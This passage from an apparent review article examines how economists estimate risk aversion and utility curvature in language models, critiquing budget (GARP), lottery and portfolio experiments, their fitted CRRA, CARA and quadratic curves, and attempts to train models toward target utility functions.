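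Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that this is not enough. In their example, Anne's CRRA parameter is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3. Both have normally distributed noise, with a variance of 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob. They choose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble with the same average payoff, first at the stakes shown and then with every amount tripled.

| Sure amount | Lottery | Anne plays safe | Bob plays safe | Anne, stakes tripled | Bob, stakes tripled |
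|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 | $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 | $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Tripling the stakes multiplies the difference in expected utility by 3^(1−r), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, while their noise stays the same. Bob therefore becomes more cautious than Anne in practice. An analyst who saw only the tripled menus would still conclude that Bob is more tolerant of risk.

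The same thing happens for any distribution of noise and, under a mild continuity condition, even when the noise varies from menu to menu. Two curves always produce reversals if the ratio of their second derivatives, u″(Bob)/u″(Anne), grows without limit. For Anne and Bob, it grows with the square root of the payoff. Sung and Wincelberg recommend families of curves that avoid this problem, such as mixtures of two CRRA curves.

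Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think this criticism is overstated. Suppose one lottery differs from another only by a little extra risk in its best payoffs. An extremely cautious chooser, who cares mostly about the worst payoff, will be nearly indifferent between them and may well choose almost at random. Keffert and Schweizer attribute this to the pair of lotteries, which they consider a bad way to measure risk aversion. They favour pairs such as a sure amount and a lottery, with noise added to the options' monetary values instead of their expected utilities.

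They agree that the standard method can mislead. When they reanalysed people's choices from a 2008 study and assumed the same noise for everyone, the individual estimates of risk aversion fell in a narrow range. Estimating each person's noise separately gave very different values.

Choices reveal the direction of the curvature more reliably than its size. In all the noise models that Sung and Wincelberg consider, people choose the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time. Under any of these noise models, if expected utility holds and a language model usually chooses a sure amount over a lottery with the same average, its utility curve can't be linear or convex over the whole range of those payoffs.

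### Budget experiments on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied the GARP test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. In the risk task, the goods were payoffs in two accounts, only one of which would pay. In the other three tasks, the goods were money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for another participant, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each task 100 times and ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans.

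To each set of choices they fitted an equation that ranks bundles by

α·x₁^ρ + (1 − α)·x₂^ρ

for positive ρ. In the risk task, x₁ is the larger payoff, α is its weight, and 1 − ρ is the CRRA parameter. In the other tasks, α is the weight on money today, the chooser's own payment or meat.

| Task | GPT-3.5 runs without a violation | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
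|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Sharing | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

Choosing at random would rarely produce these scores, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But the scores provide no evidence of concavity, because by Afriat's theorem any set of choices that satisfies GARP fits a concave utility function.

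The fitted values of ρ are more informative, but only for the risk task. Chen and colleagues allowed no value above 1, because a chooser with ρ = 1 puts everything into one good and a higher ρ would produce the same choices. The estimate of 0.488 is far below that limit because GPT-3.5 usually bought some of each good. If the equation is right, GPT-3.5's curve for money was concave, with a CRRA parameter of about 0.51. The fitted α is so close to 0.5 that the fit includes almost no probability weighting.

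In the sharing and food tasks, a low ρ indicates only a preference for mixtures of the two goods. Chen and colleagues raised the whole sum to the power 1/ρ in these tasks, so doubling both goods doubles utility. The same choices would also fit a function in which doubling both goods quadruples utility.

A simple arithmetic rule would also produce nearly the same estimates. The prompts stated prices as the number of units that one point buys. Suppose a model divides its points in proportion to those numbers, so that if a point buys 2 units of A or 1 of B, the model spends 67 points on A and 33 on B. A utility maximiser with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 would make exactly the same choices. GPT-3.5's estimates are close to both values in all four tasks, whereas people's ρ ranged from 0.330 to 0.981. It would be odd for curvature to be the same for gambles, delays, gifts and food, so this kind of rule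 seems at least as plausible an explanation as a utility function.

Consistency also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt stated how many points one unit costs, with the budgets unchanged, the mean CCEI fell to 0.901 for risk and 0.698 for sharing. In the risk task, GPT-3.5 almost stopped responding to prices, and the correlation between relative prices and relative quantities went from −0.984 to −0.053. People also became less consistent, but their drop was smaller.

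Replacing the free allocation with a list of 11 options lowered the mean CCEI to between 0.780 and 0.908. Part of this drop could be an artefact, because even a perfect utility maximiser can violate GARP when the options are discrete. But with 11 evenly spaced options, a perfect maximiser would still score at least 0.9, and 51 per cent of runs in the risk task scored below that. Chen and colleagues did not fit a utility function to the choices in either condition.

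Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. In the risk task, the mean CCEI was 1.000 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 0.980 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B. Using multiple-choice answers or putting all 25 decisions in one prompt made the two small models less consistent. Neither change made the two large models less consistent, so not all language models share GPT-3.5's trouble with lists of options.

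Wang, Yao and colleagues also told the models to act as people of various ages, occupations and backgrounds. These personas did not change the consistency scores in the budget tasks, but occupational and other personas did change the models' preferences in separate games. A model can therefore have different preferences and be equally consistent. However, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

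Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the axiom beyond money and food by giving about forty models a structured set of ethical scenarios. At least one model from each provider behaved almost as if it were maximising a utility function. Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty in evaluating or training models, because researchers can compute it without knowing the right answers. He stresses that many utility functions can fit the same finite data and that a perfectly consistent model may still have terrible goals. He adds that the tests by Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He also discusses a stricter axiom for portfolio choices, which holds exactly when the choices fit expected utility with a concave curve and some set of beliefs about the probabilities. Unlike testing GARP, testing this axiom could provide evidence against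 concavity.

Choices can satisfy GARP even if no utility function produced them. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) generated artificial consumers to train a model that forecasts demand. Their program draws each purchase at random and redraws it if it would violate GARP. The program contains no utility function, yet by Afriat's theorem a concave one fits every consumer whose purchases satisfy GARP. Real people did worse in the experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev used to test their forecasts. It had three goods and 50 budgets, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870.

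Even splits are also weak evidence of a concave curve. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most language models divide money equally in games where one player decides how much to give another. They explained this with a standard equation for inequality aversion, in which utility is linear in a player's own money but falls as the gap between the two players' payoffs grows. The estimated aversion was stronger than in similar experiments with people, but hiding the social setting moved the models towards maximising their own payoffs.

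### Curvature across different trade-offs

*Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* finds that people's median curvature ranges from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the trade-off, even after correcting for errors in their answers. On a power curve, doubling consumption reduces marginal utility by about a third if the curvature is 0.6, and by a factor of more than 9,000 if it is 13.2.

People's curves were more concave for risk than for inequality, and both fell between the two extremes, altruism and the timing of consumption. Inequality aversion was measured by asking how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one, which is close to what most people mean by diminishing marginal utility. Different questions about the same kind of trade-off gave estimates that correlated above 0.8, so the answers were not just noise. But aversion to risk and aversion to inequality correlated at only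 about 0.3, so one accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in the other. Someone's caution about lotteries is a poor guide to how much more they think a dollar is worth to the poor.

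## Lottery experiments that compare several utility shapes

To find which utility shape best predicts a model's choices, researchers need to fit several families of curves to the same choices. Wang and colleagues fitted ten families to the choices of six small open models. Their fitted parameters make the best-fitting curve concave for all six models, which contradicts their conclusion that the best-fitting utility is "often not a simple concave function". However, most of these fits are too poor or too uncertain to support any shape.

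### Ten candidate curves

Every menu in the study offered two lotteries, each with two positive payoffs. In one, option A pays $500 with 60 per cent probability and $200 otherwise, while option B pays $1,000 with 30 per cent probability and $50 otherwise. The table lists the curves Wang and colleagues fitted and the shapes each could take, given their priors.

| Family | Utility of a payoff x | Possible shapes |
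|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | linear |
| Power | x^α | concave if α < 1, convex if α > 1 |
| Quadratic | ax − bx² | concave |
| CRRA | (x^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r) | concave |
| CARA | (1 − e^(−αx)) / α | concave |
| HARA | ((1 − γ)/γ)·(a + bx)^γ | concave |
| Expo-power ("SAHA") | (1 − e^(−αx^(1−θ))) / α | concave wherever it rises |
| Prospect theory | x^α for gains | same as power |
| Friedman-Savage | three power curves joined together | concave, then convex, then concave |
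| Epstein-Zin | explained below | concave |

CARA stands for constant absolute risk aversion. Adding $1,000 to every payoff leaves a CARA chooser's risk premium unchanged in dollars, whereas a CRRA chooser's premium shrinks. HARA, or hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, is a general formula that includes CARA and CRRA as special cases. "SAHA" in the results is the economist Atanu Saha's expo-power curve, which applies the CARA formula to a power of the payoff. This lets a chooser become more cautious, relative to the stakes, as the stakes grow.

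Only three of the ten families could bend upwards anywhere. One of them, prospect theory, reduces to the power curve here because the menus contained no losses and the reference point was zero. For another, the Friedman-Savage curve, the expected exponents under the priors were about 0.7 for the outer stretches and 1.3 for the middle one, with the first join at about a quarter of the largest payoff. With those exponents, the slope jumps more than a hundredfold at a join of $1,250, so the formula would poorly fit a model whose utility curve has a gently convex stretch.

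Given two 50-50 lotteries with the same average payoff, a chooser with a convex utility curve would always take the one with the wider spread. A chooser with an S-shaped curve that is convex below $500 and concave above it would gamble when all the payoffs are below $500 and play safe when all of them are above. A chooser with a Friedman-Savage curve would gamble only in the middle range, for example when a win would raise a modest sum to a large one.

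### The best fit for each model

For each model, the table gives the family that best predicted held-out choices when the lotteries had different averages, and that family's accuracy on the menus with equal averages.

| Model | Best family | Accuracy, different averages | Accuracy, equal averages | Fitted curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Epstein-Zin | 93.9% | 83.0% | α = 3.53 |
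| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CRRA | 82.7% | 68.6% | r above 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRRA | 74.9% | 68.6% | r above 0 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Epstein-Zin | 73.7% | 64.1% | α = 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Epstein-Zin | 69.6% | 63.9% | α = 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Expo-power | 60.1% | 55.6% | α = 0.04, θ = 0.59 |

The two "Instruct" models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, fit best. Wang and colleagues concluded that such models behave more like standard utility maximisers than models without this training or models with further training in reasoning.

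The prior forced the CRRA curves for the two Qwen models to be concave. The expo-power curve for the DeepSeek model is also concave, because α is positive and θ lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues did not plot the remaining three fits, which are Epstein-Zin.

The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin designed their utility function for choices over time. It separates a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to move consumption between the present and the future. Wang and colleagues adapted it to a single lottery in two steps:

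C = (Σ pᵢ·xᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

U = ((1 − d)·ε^ρ + d·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ψ

Here d is a discount factor, ψ describes the willingness to shift consumption over time, and ε is a tiny constant that replaces present consumption. The first line is the certainty equivalent of a CRRA chooser with r = α. In the second line, U rises with C whatever the values of d and ψ, so the ranking of one-period lotteries depends only on α and is identical to the CRRA ranking. A positive α means a concave curve, just as a positive r does.

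The estimate of 3.53 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corresponds to a very cautious chooser, who would value option A in the example at $272 although its average payoff is $380. The prior made an estimate this high very unlikely, so the model's choices must have raised it.

For the other two Epstein-Zin models, the choices barely changed the estimate of α. The prior for α had a mean of 0.80 and a 94 per cent interval from 0 to 1.88. After thousands of choices, the interval was 0.00 to 1.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.00 to 1.84 for Qwen2.5-MATH-7B. These curves are concave because the prior was, and the intervals extend down to 0, where utility is linear.

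### Why identical rankings got different scores

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CRRA scored only 55.8 per cent against 93.9 for Epstein-Zin, although the two should predict equally well if they rank lotteries identically. The gap probably arises because CRRA utilities differ so little at high values of r. At r = 3.53, the expected utilities of options A and B differ by only 0.000013. The prior made values of b above 4 unlikely, and at b = 4 the logistic rule gives the much better option a probability of 50.001 per cent. CRRA with such a high r therefore could not explain strong preferences, so the fit was unlikely to select it. Epstein-Zin reduces this problem by converting expected utility back into something closer to a sum of money before adding the noise.

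Keffert and Schweizer describe the general problem that the magnitude of differences in expected utility changes completely as risk aversion changes, while differences between certainty equivalents stay on a monetary scale. Wang and colleagues divided payoffs by 250 for the CARA curve but not for the CRRA curve. The same division would have raised the CRRA difference in the example from 0.000013 to about 16.

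CRRA's lead for the Qwen models is just as uninformative about shape. A CRRA curve with r = 0.56, one of the two Qwen estimates, ranks every lottery the same way as a power curve with an exponent of 0.44. Yet the power family scored 71.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 12 points below CRRA. The power and prospect theory formulas are also the same for gains, but on the menus with equal averages they scored 42.5 and 62.4 per cent for that model.

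Some of the scores cannot be right. In the results for menus with different averages, the accuracies of the two Qwen models agree to two decimal places for six of the seven families, which suggests a copying error. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on menus with equal averages, the CARA curve scored 20.1 per cent and the Epstein-Zin curve 83.0 per cent. That gap of 63 points is too large for two concave curves. When two lotteries have the same average and both payoffs of one lie between the payoffs of the other, every concave curve gives the narrower one the higher expected utility. About two thirds of the menus generated by this method have that structure. Any two concave curves predict the same choice on those menus, so their overall scores can differ by at most about 34 points.

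At least one of those two fits must therefore be faulty. If the Epstein-Zin score is right, the model usually chose the safer option, but if the CARA score is right, it usually chose the riskier one, and a convex curve would have predicted its choices far better than a concave curve.

The DeepSeek result doesn't support any shape. Its Epstein-Zin curve correctly predicted only 31.2 per cent of choices, so predicting the opposite choice each time would have scored 68.8 per cent, well above the "best" family's 60.1. A poor fit to a concave curve isn't evidence of a convex one, because the model could be answering erratically or following a rule unrelated to utility.

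Textbook utility curves often predicted the models' choices badly, and that is all that remains of the non-concave finding. This is weaker than the claim that marginal utility rises, and it does not conflict with *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which reports risk aversion in every model it tested on portfolio choices.

### Taking the higher average

The obvious baseline for these accuracies is a linear utility function, which predicts that the model will choose the lottery with the higher average payoff. Wang and colleagues list the linear curve among their candidates, but their full accuracy tables don't include it or the quadratic and Friedman-Savage curves.

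Many newer models usually choose the option with the higher average payoff. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models a sure amount or a 50/50 gamble, with gains and losses between £0.20 and £12. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble on 94 to nearly 100 per cent of trials when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and on at most 10 per cent when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed this pattern less closely.

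When the gamble's average payout equalled the sure amount, most of the models took the gamble on only 11 to 38 per cent of trials. If this comes from a curved utility function, the curve must be nearly straight. With a CRRA parameter of 0.05, for instance, an even chance of £10 or nothing is worth £4.82, which is low enough to make a sure £5 preferable, but so slight a curve would rarely change other choices. A model that compares averages and takes the sure amount when they are equal would behave in much the same way. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models, partly because it can capture this preference for the sure amount at ties. No curve fitted Llama 4 Maverick well.

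Two other models departed from the rule. GPT-4o mini gambled on 54 per cent of the trials where the gamble had the lower average, and on 57 per cent of ties. Those rates are close to what random choice would produce, so they are weak evidence of a convex curve. Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled, even when the gamble had the higher average.

Mikaelson and colleagues found that successive OpenAI models came closer to this rule. The models chose between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The estimated certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a chooser who compares averages and takes the sure 10 tokens at a tie would get an estimate of about 9.5. On a CRRA curve, GPT-4.1's value corresponds to an r of about 0.29.

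Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are calculating the average payoff. Their evidence is that earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or when all the sure amounts appeared in one prompt, both of which make the calculation easier. If this explanation is right, a straight fitted curve reflects how the model calculates and is weak evidence of how much it values an extra token.

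The same models were less risk-neutral about large sums of money. In another experiment, each gamble had an equal chance of paying half or one and a half times its average payout, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the average, and the CRRA parameter that would produce the same discount.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Equivalent r | Discount at $10 million | Equivalent r |
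|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | 0 | about 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | 0.4 | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | 0.4 | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | 0.7 | about 24% | 1.9 |

Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4 per cent of the average at every scale.

On a CRRA curve, the percentage discount would be the same at $10 and at $10 million, so no single value of r describes the four models in the table. On a CARA curve, the discount grows too quickly with the stakes. A chooser who discounts by 5 per cent at $10 would discount by nearly 50 per cent at $1,000. Within expected utility theory, fitting the answers requires a concave curve on which caution grows slowly with the stakes, as it can on the expo-power curve. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the human tendency to be more careful with larger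 sums, or that safety training made them cautious about serious consequences.

### Studies that fit CRRA alone

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* uses CRRA curves, where r can be positive or negative, to compare GPT-4o and o1-mini, two older OpenAI models, with survey respondents in four cities. The prompt gave the model a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked it to answer as that person. The model made each choice three times, and the majority answer counted.

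| City | People surveyed | r, people | r, GPT-4o | r, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

Every estimate is above 0, so all the fitted curves are concave. GPT-4o was more cautious than the people it imitated in all four cities, and o1-mini was in three of them. The differences can be large. One Sydney lottery paid 20 or 0.5 with even chances, an average of 10.25. The estimates imply a certainty equivalent of 7.3 for the people, 5.6 for o1-mini and 1.7 for GPT-4o.

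These numbers describe the models' predictions about other people, and the prompts may have affected those predictions. The prompts described the survey as being about risk attitudes and included an instruction to focus on comparing expected values. A model that followed this instruction literally would have appeared risk-neutral, so the instruction cannot explain the models' caution, but it may have reduced it.

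The menus in Sydney and Hong Kong were also poorly suited to detecting a convex curve. In eight of the nine choices, the lottery had a higher average payoff than the sure amount, so risk-neutral and risk-seeking choosers would both take the lottery. Only the remaining choice could separate them, and in the Sydney version it does so only if r is below about −0.4. Without noise, every chooser with r between about −0.4 and 0.14 would give the same nine answers in that version. The Dhaka and Nanjing surveys instead offered ten choices between a lottery with similar payoffs and one with a wide spread. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10 to 100 per cent, so a risk-seeking chooser would switch early to the wider lottery.

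GPT-4o's estimates range from 0.357 to 1.620, so the value depends heavily on the menus, the personas or both. Using Chinese prompts raised GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing from 0.357 to 0.951 and moved both models' estimates for the two Chinese cities further from the respondents'.

Comparing values of r across such different stakes is also risky because of the reversals Sung and Wincelberg describe, in which a chooser with a lower r takes the safe option more often once the stakes rise. Using CARA instead would not help, as they prove that CARA curves produce the same reversals when an experimenter adds a large enough sum to every payoff.

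Role-play can also produce a convex fit. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had two small models answer as 400 invented people. When they fitted prospect theory to the answers, the exponent for gains was about 1.22 (convex) for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 1.005 (almost exactly linear) for OLMo 2 7B. Neither exponent varied much with the persona's age or gender, although both models had described women and older people as more risk-averse when asked directly.

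### Changing the curve

Wang and colleagues also tried to give their models particular utility functions. Prompts changed the models' scores on a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, where higher scores mean more appetite for risk. The two base models, which had no instruction training, scored in the mid to high 20s with neutral prompts, in the low 20s when told to be cautious, and between 30 and 45 when told to be aggressive.

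Getting a model to follow a specific curve was harder. Wang and colleagues used a target utility function to generate sample choices and put up to 40 of them in the prompt, but the models did not get better at predicting the choices the function implied on new menus.

Further training worked. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the target's answer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make that answer more likely relative to the alternative. The table shows the range of accuracy on new menus across the six models. The ceiling is the target function's own score, which is below 100 per cent because the sample choices included random noise.

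| Target | Shape | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, r = 1 | concave | 78–86% | 85–92% | 94% |
| CRRA, r = 0.71 | concave | 78–89% | 86–94% | 97% |
| CRRA, r = −5 | convex | 75–94% | 94–98% | 99.9% |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | concave | 58–97% | 88–96% | 99% |
| CARA, α = 2 | concave | 66–94% | 86–92% | 99% |
| Prospect theory, reference point of $500 | convex below $500, concave above | 77–87% | 85–93% | 95% |

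The models learned convex and S-shaped targets about as well as concave ones, so nothing in their design forces them to treat money as having diminishing marginal utility. But a model can score high without learning the whole curve. With r = −5, utility is proportional to the sixth power of the payoff, so a $1,000 prize has 64 times the utility of a $500 prize. A model could match this target on most menus by always choosing the lottery with the largest prize.

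Tests on other tasks give some evidence that the training changed more than the answers to one kind of question. When the menus had four lotteries instead of two, the DPO-trained models chose the target's option 71 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. On the survey of financial risk tolerance, models trained towards r = −5 scored 28 to 31, and those trained towards r = 1 scored 22 to 27. In a questionnaire on everyday risks, a Qwen model trained towards r = −5 became more willing to take financial risks and rated risky activities as less dangerous. Its answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life changed much less.

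## Portfolio experiments that read the model's internal scores

Lottery studies list every payoff and its probability. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster instead described each option by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible returns spread around that average. All twelve models they tested were risk-averse, and their fitted utility functions were concave. But Buchanan and Foster assumed a quadratic function, and a model could give much the same answers without having a concave utility curve for money.

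### Choosing between portfolios

Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected annual return and standard deviation, and told the model to answer only A or B. In one example, A had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while B had 12% and 20%. The pairs came from a grid of 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For the main estimates, Buchanan and Foster kept only pairs where the portfolio with the higher expected return also had the higher standard deviation.

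Seven of the models were open, so their logit scores for A and B could be read directly. These models were shown 680 menus, each in both orders, and the log-odds were averaged across the two orders to remove position bias. For the five closed models, the parameters were estimated by maximum likelihood from 20 answers to each of 400 menus in each order.

The utility of a portfolio was

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

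Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and R is the average of the squared return. A chooser with β = 0 simply maximises the expected return. A positive β penalises risk, and a negative β rewards it. At β = 0.004, the example works out as follows:

- Portfolio A: R = 10² + 5² = 125, so V = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.
- Portfolio B: R = 20² + 12² = 544, so V = 12 − 2.2 = 9.8.

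The chooser takes B and would switch to A only if β were above 0.0167. If B's standard deviation were 40% instead of 20%, it would switch above about 0.0043.

Because the softmax rule has the same form as the logistic one, Buchanan and Foster treated the gap between the two logit scores as a utility difference multiplied by a constant, κ:

score gap = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

where Δ is the difference between the two portfolios. A regression of the gap on Δμ and ΔR gives two slopes. The first is κ, and β is minus the second divided by the first.

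### Risk aversion in all twelve models

The fit column gives R² (the share of variation explained) for the open models and pseudo-R² for the closed ones, so fit values can't be compared between the two groups. The last three columns are consistency scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | β | κ | Fit | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Useless third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 0.889 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
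| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 0.936 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.911 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.886 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.897 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.634 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
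| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.886 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.425 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

The method did not force β to be positive, so its sign is a finding, whereas Wang and colleagues' prior guaranteed that their CRRA curves would be concave. β also differs greatly between models. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. To accept a standard deviation of 40% instead, a chooser with the lowest β in the table would need an expected return of about 12%, and one with the highest β would need about 23%.

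Models also differ in how strongly they prefer the better option. In the example with returns of 5% and 12%, the fitted values imply that Gemma 4 picks B more than 99.9% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B picks it only 53% of the time, mainly because Llama's κ is so small.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found more variety in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, where 30 models ranged from risk-averse to risk-seeking. They also found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty moved models towards risk aversion. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) reported the same effect among 50 models. All twelve models in the portfolio study had received instruction training, which may be one reason none was risk-seeking.

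The high R² values for the open models partly reflect the choice of menus. An algorithm picked the 680 menus that would estimate κ and β most precisely, assuming the equation was correct, and it favoured large differences in μ and R. On menus drawn at random from the same grid, R² fell to between 0.48 and 0.71. Logit scores contain no sampling noise, so any variation the equation leaves unexplained is a departure from its assumed form.

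The estimates of β changed by at most 12 per cent on the random menus, but κ rose for all seven models, by 7 to 47 per cent. Under the equation, κ should be the same for any set of menus. The scores seem to respond less than proportionally to large differences between two portfolios.

### Identical portfolios and a useless third option

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices were consistent enough to describe with a utility function. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower deviation than the alternative. If a model preferred A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 86 per cent of the time.

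Most models favoured one letter when both options were the same portfolio. A score of 1 in the "identical portfolios" column means the model was equally likely to choose A or B, and a score of 0 means it always chose the same letter. This position bias had no effect when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. But when higher return came with higher risk, the open models picked the same position in both orders 14 per cent of the time, rising to 42 per cent when the portfolios had nearly equal utility.

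The last test added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two on both return and risk. Under the logistic model, adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to those odds changing by a factor of about 15, while Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 18 per cent.

These scores exaggerate the difference between the two models, because a large κ turns small changes in utility into large changes in odds. Dividing the change in log-odds by κ converts it into percentage points of expected return. On that scale, the third option shifted Gemma 4's preference by roughly 1.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by roughly 4.2. Llama 3.1 8B was therefore less stable in terms of return, even though it had the best score and Gemma 4 had the worst.

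### Training a model towards a chosen β

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β. For each training menu, they calculated the score gap that the target utility function would produce and adjusted the model's weights to bring its gap closer to that target. They added penalties to discourage position bias, answers other than A or B, and changes in the odds when a worse third option appeared. They tested the training on new menus.

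| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | R² | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Useless third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.994 | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by the paper's standard errors, although the paper states that they lie inside. The estimates are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets. These differences hardly matter in practice. For a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% deviation, they change utility by the equivalent of 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points of return.

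This experiment shows that the method can recover a quadratic utility function when a model has one, but not that the original models had one. Both of Buchanan and Foster's targets were concave quadratics. A high R² would be better evidence if they had also trained a model on a non-quadratic utility function and found that the quadratic fitted it badly.

### From β to marginal utility

If the utility of a return x is

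u(x) = x − βx²

then averaging over all the possible returns gives exactly μ − βR. Marginal utility is 1 − 2βx, which falls as x rises whenever β is positive. At β = 0.004, going from a return of 0 to 10% adds 9.6 units of utility, going from 10% to 20% adds 8.8, and going from 20% to 30% adds 8.0.

On a quadratic curve, marginal utility falls to zero at x = 1/(2β) and then turns negative, so a higher return lowers utility. The turning point is a return of about 161% for the lowest estimate of β and 44% for the highest, which is Ministral's. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, stress that every possible return has to lie below this point, not only the average. If returns follow a bell curve, the riskiest portfolio with an 18% expected return will exceed 44% about a third of the time. Ministral's fitted curve therefore cannot be a sensible utility function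 for the whole experiment.

Johnstone and Lindley recount a 1969 argument by the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch that shows the problem. It can be adapted to two portfolios from the grid. The first has an equal chance of gaining 38% or losing 22%, and the second has an equal chance of gaining 58% or losing 22%. Everyone who wants more money should prefer the second. Their expected returns are 8% and 18%, and their standard deviations are 30% and 40%. Ministral's fitted function gives them utilities of −3.0 and −3.9, so it ranks the worse portfolio higher. A model shown only the expected returns and standard deviations lacks the information needed to identify the second portfolio as better.

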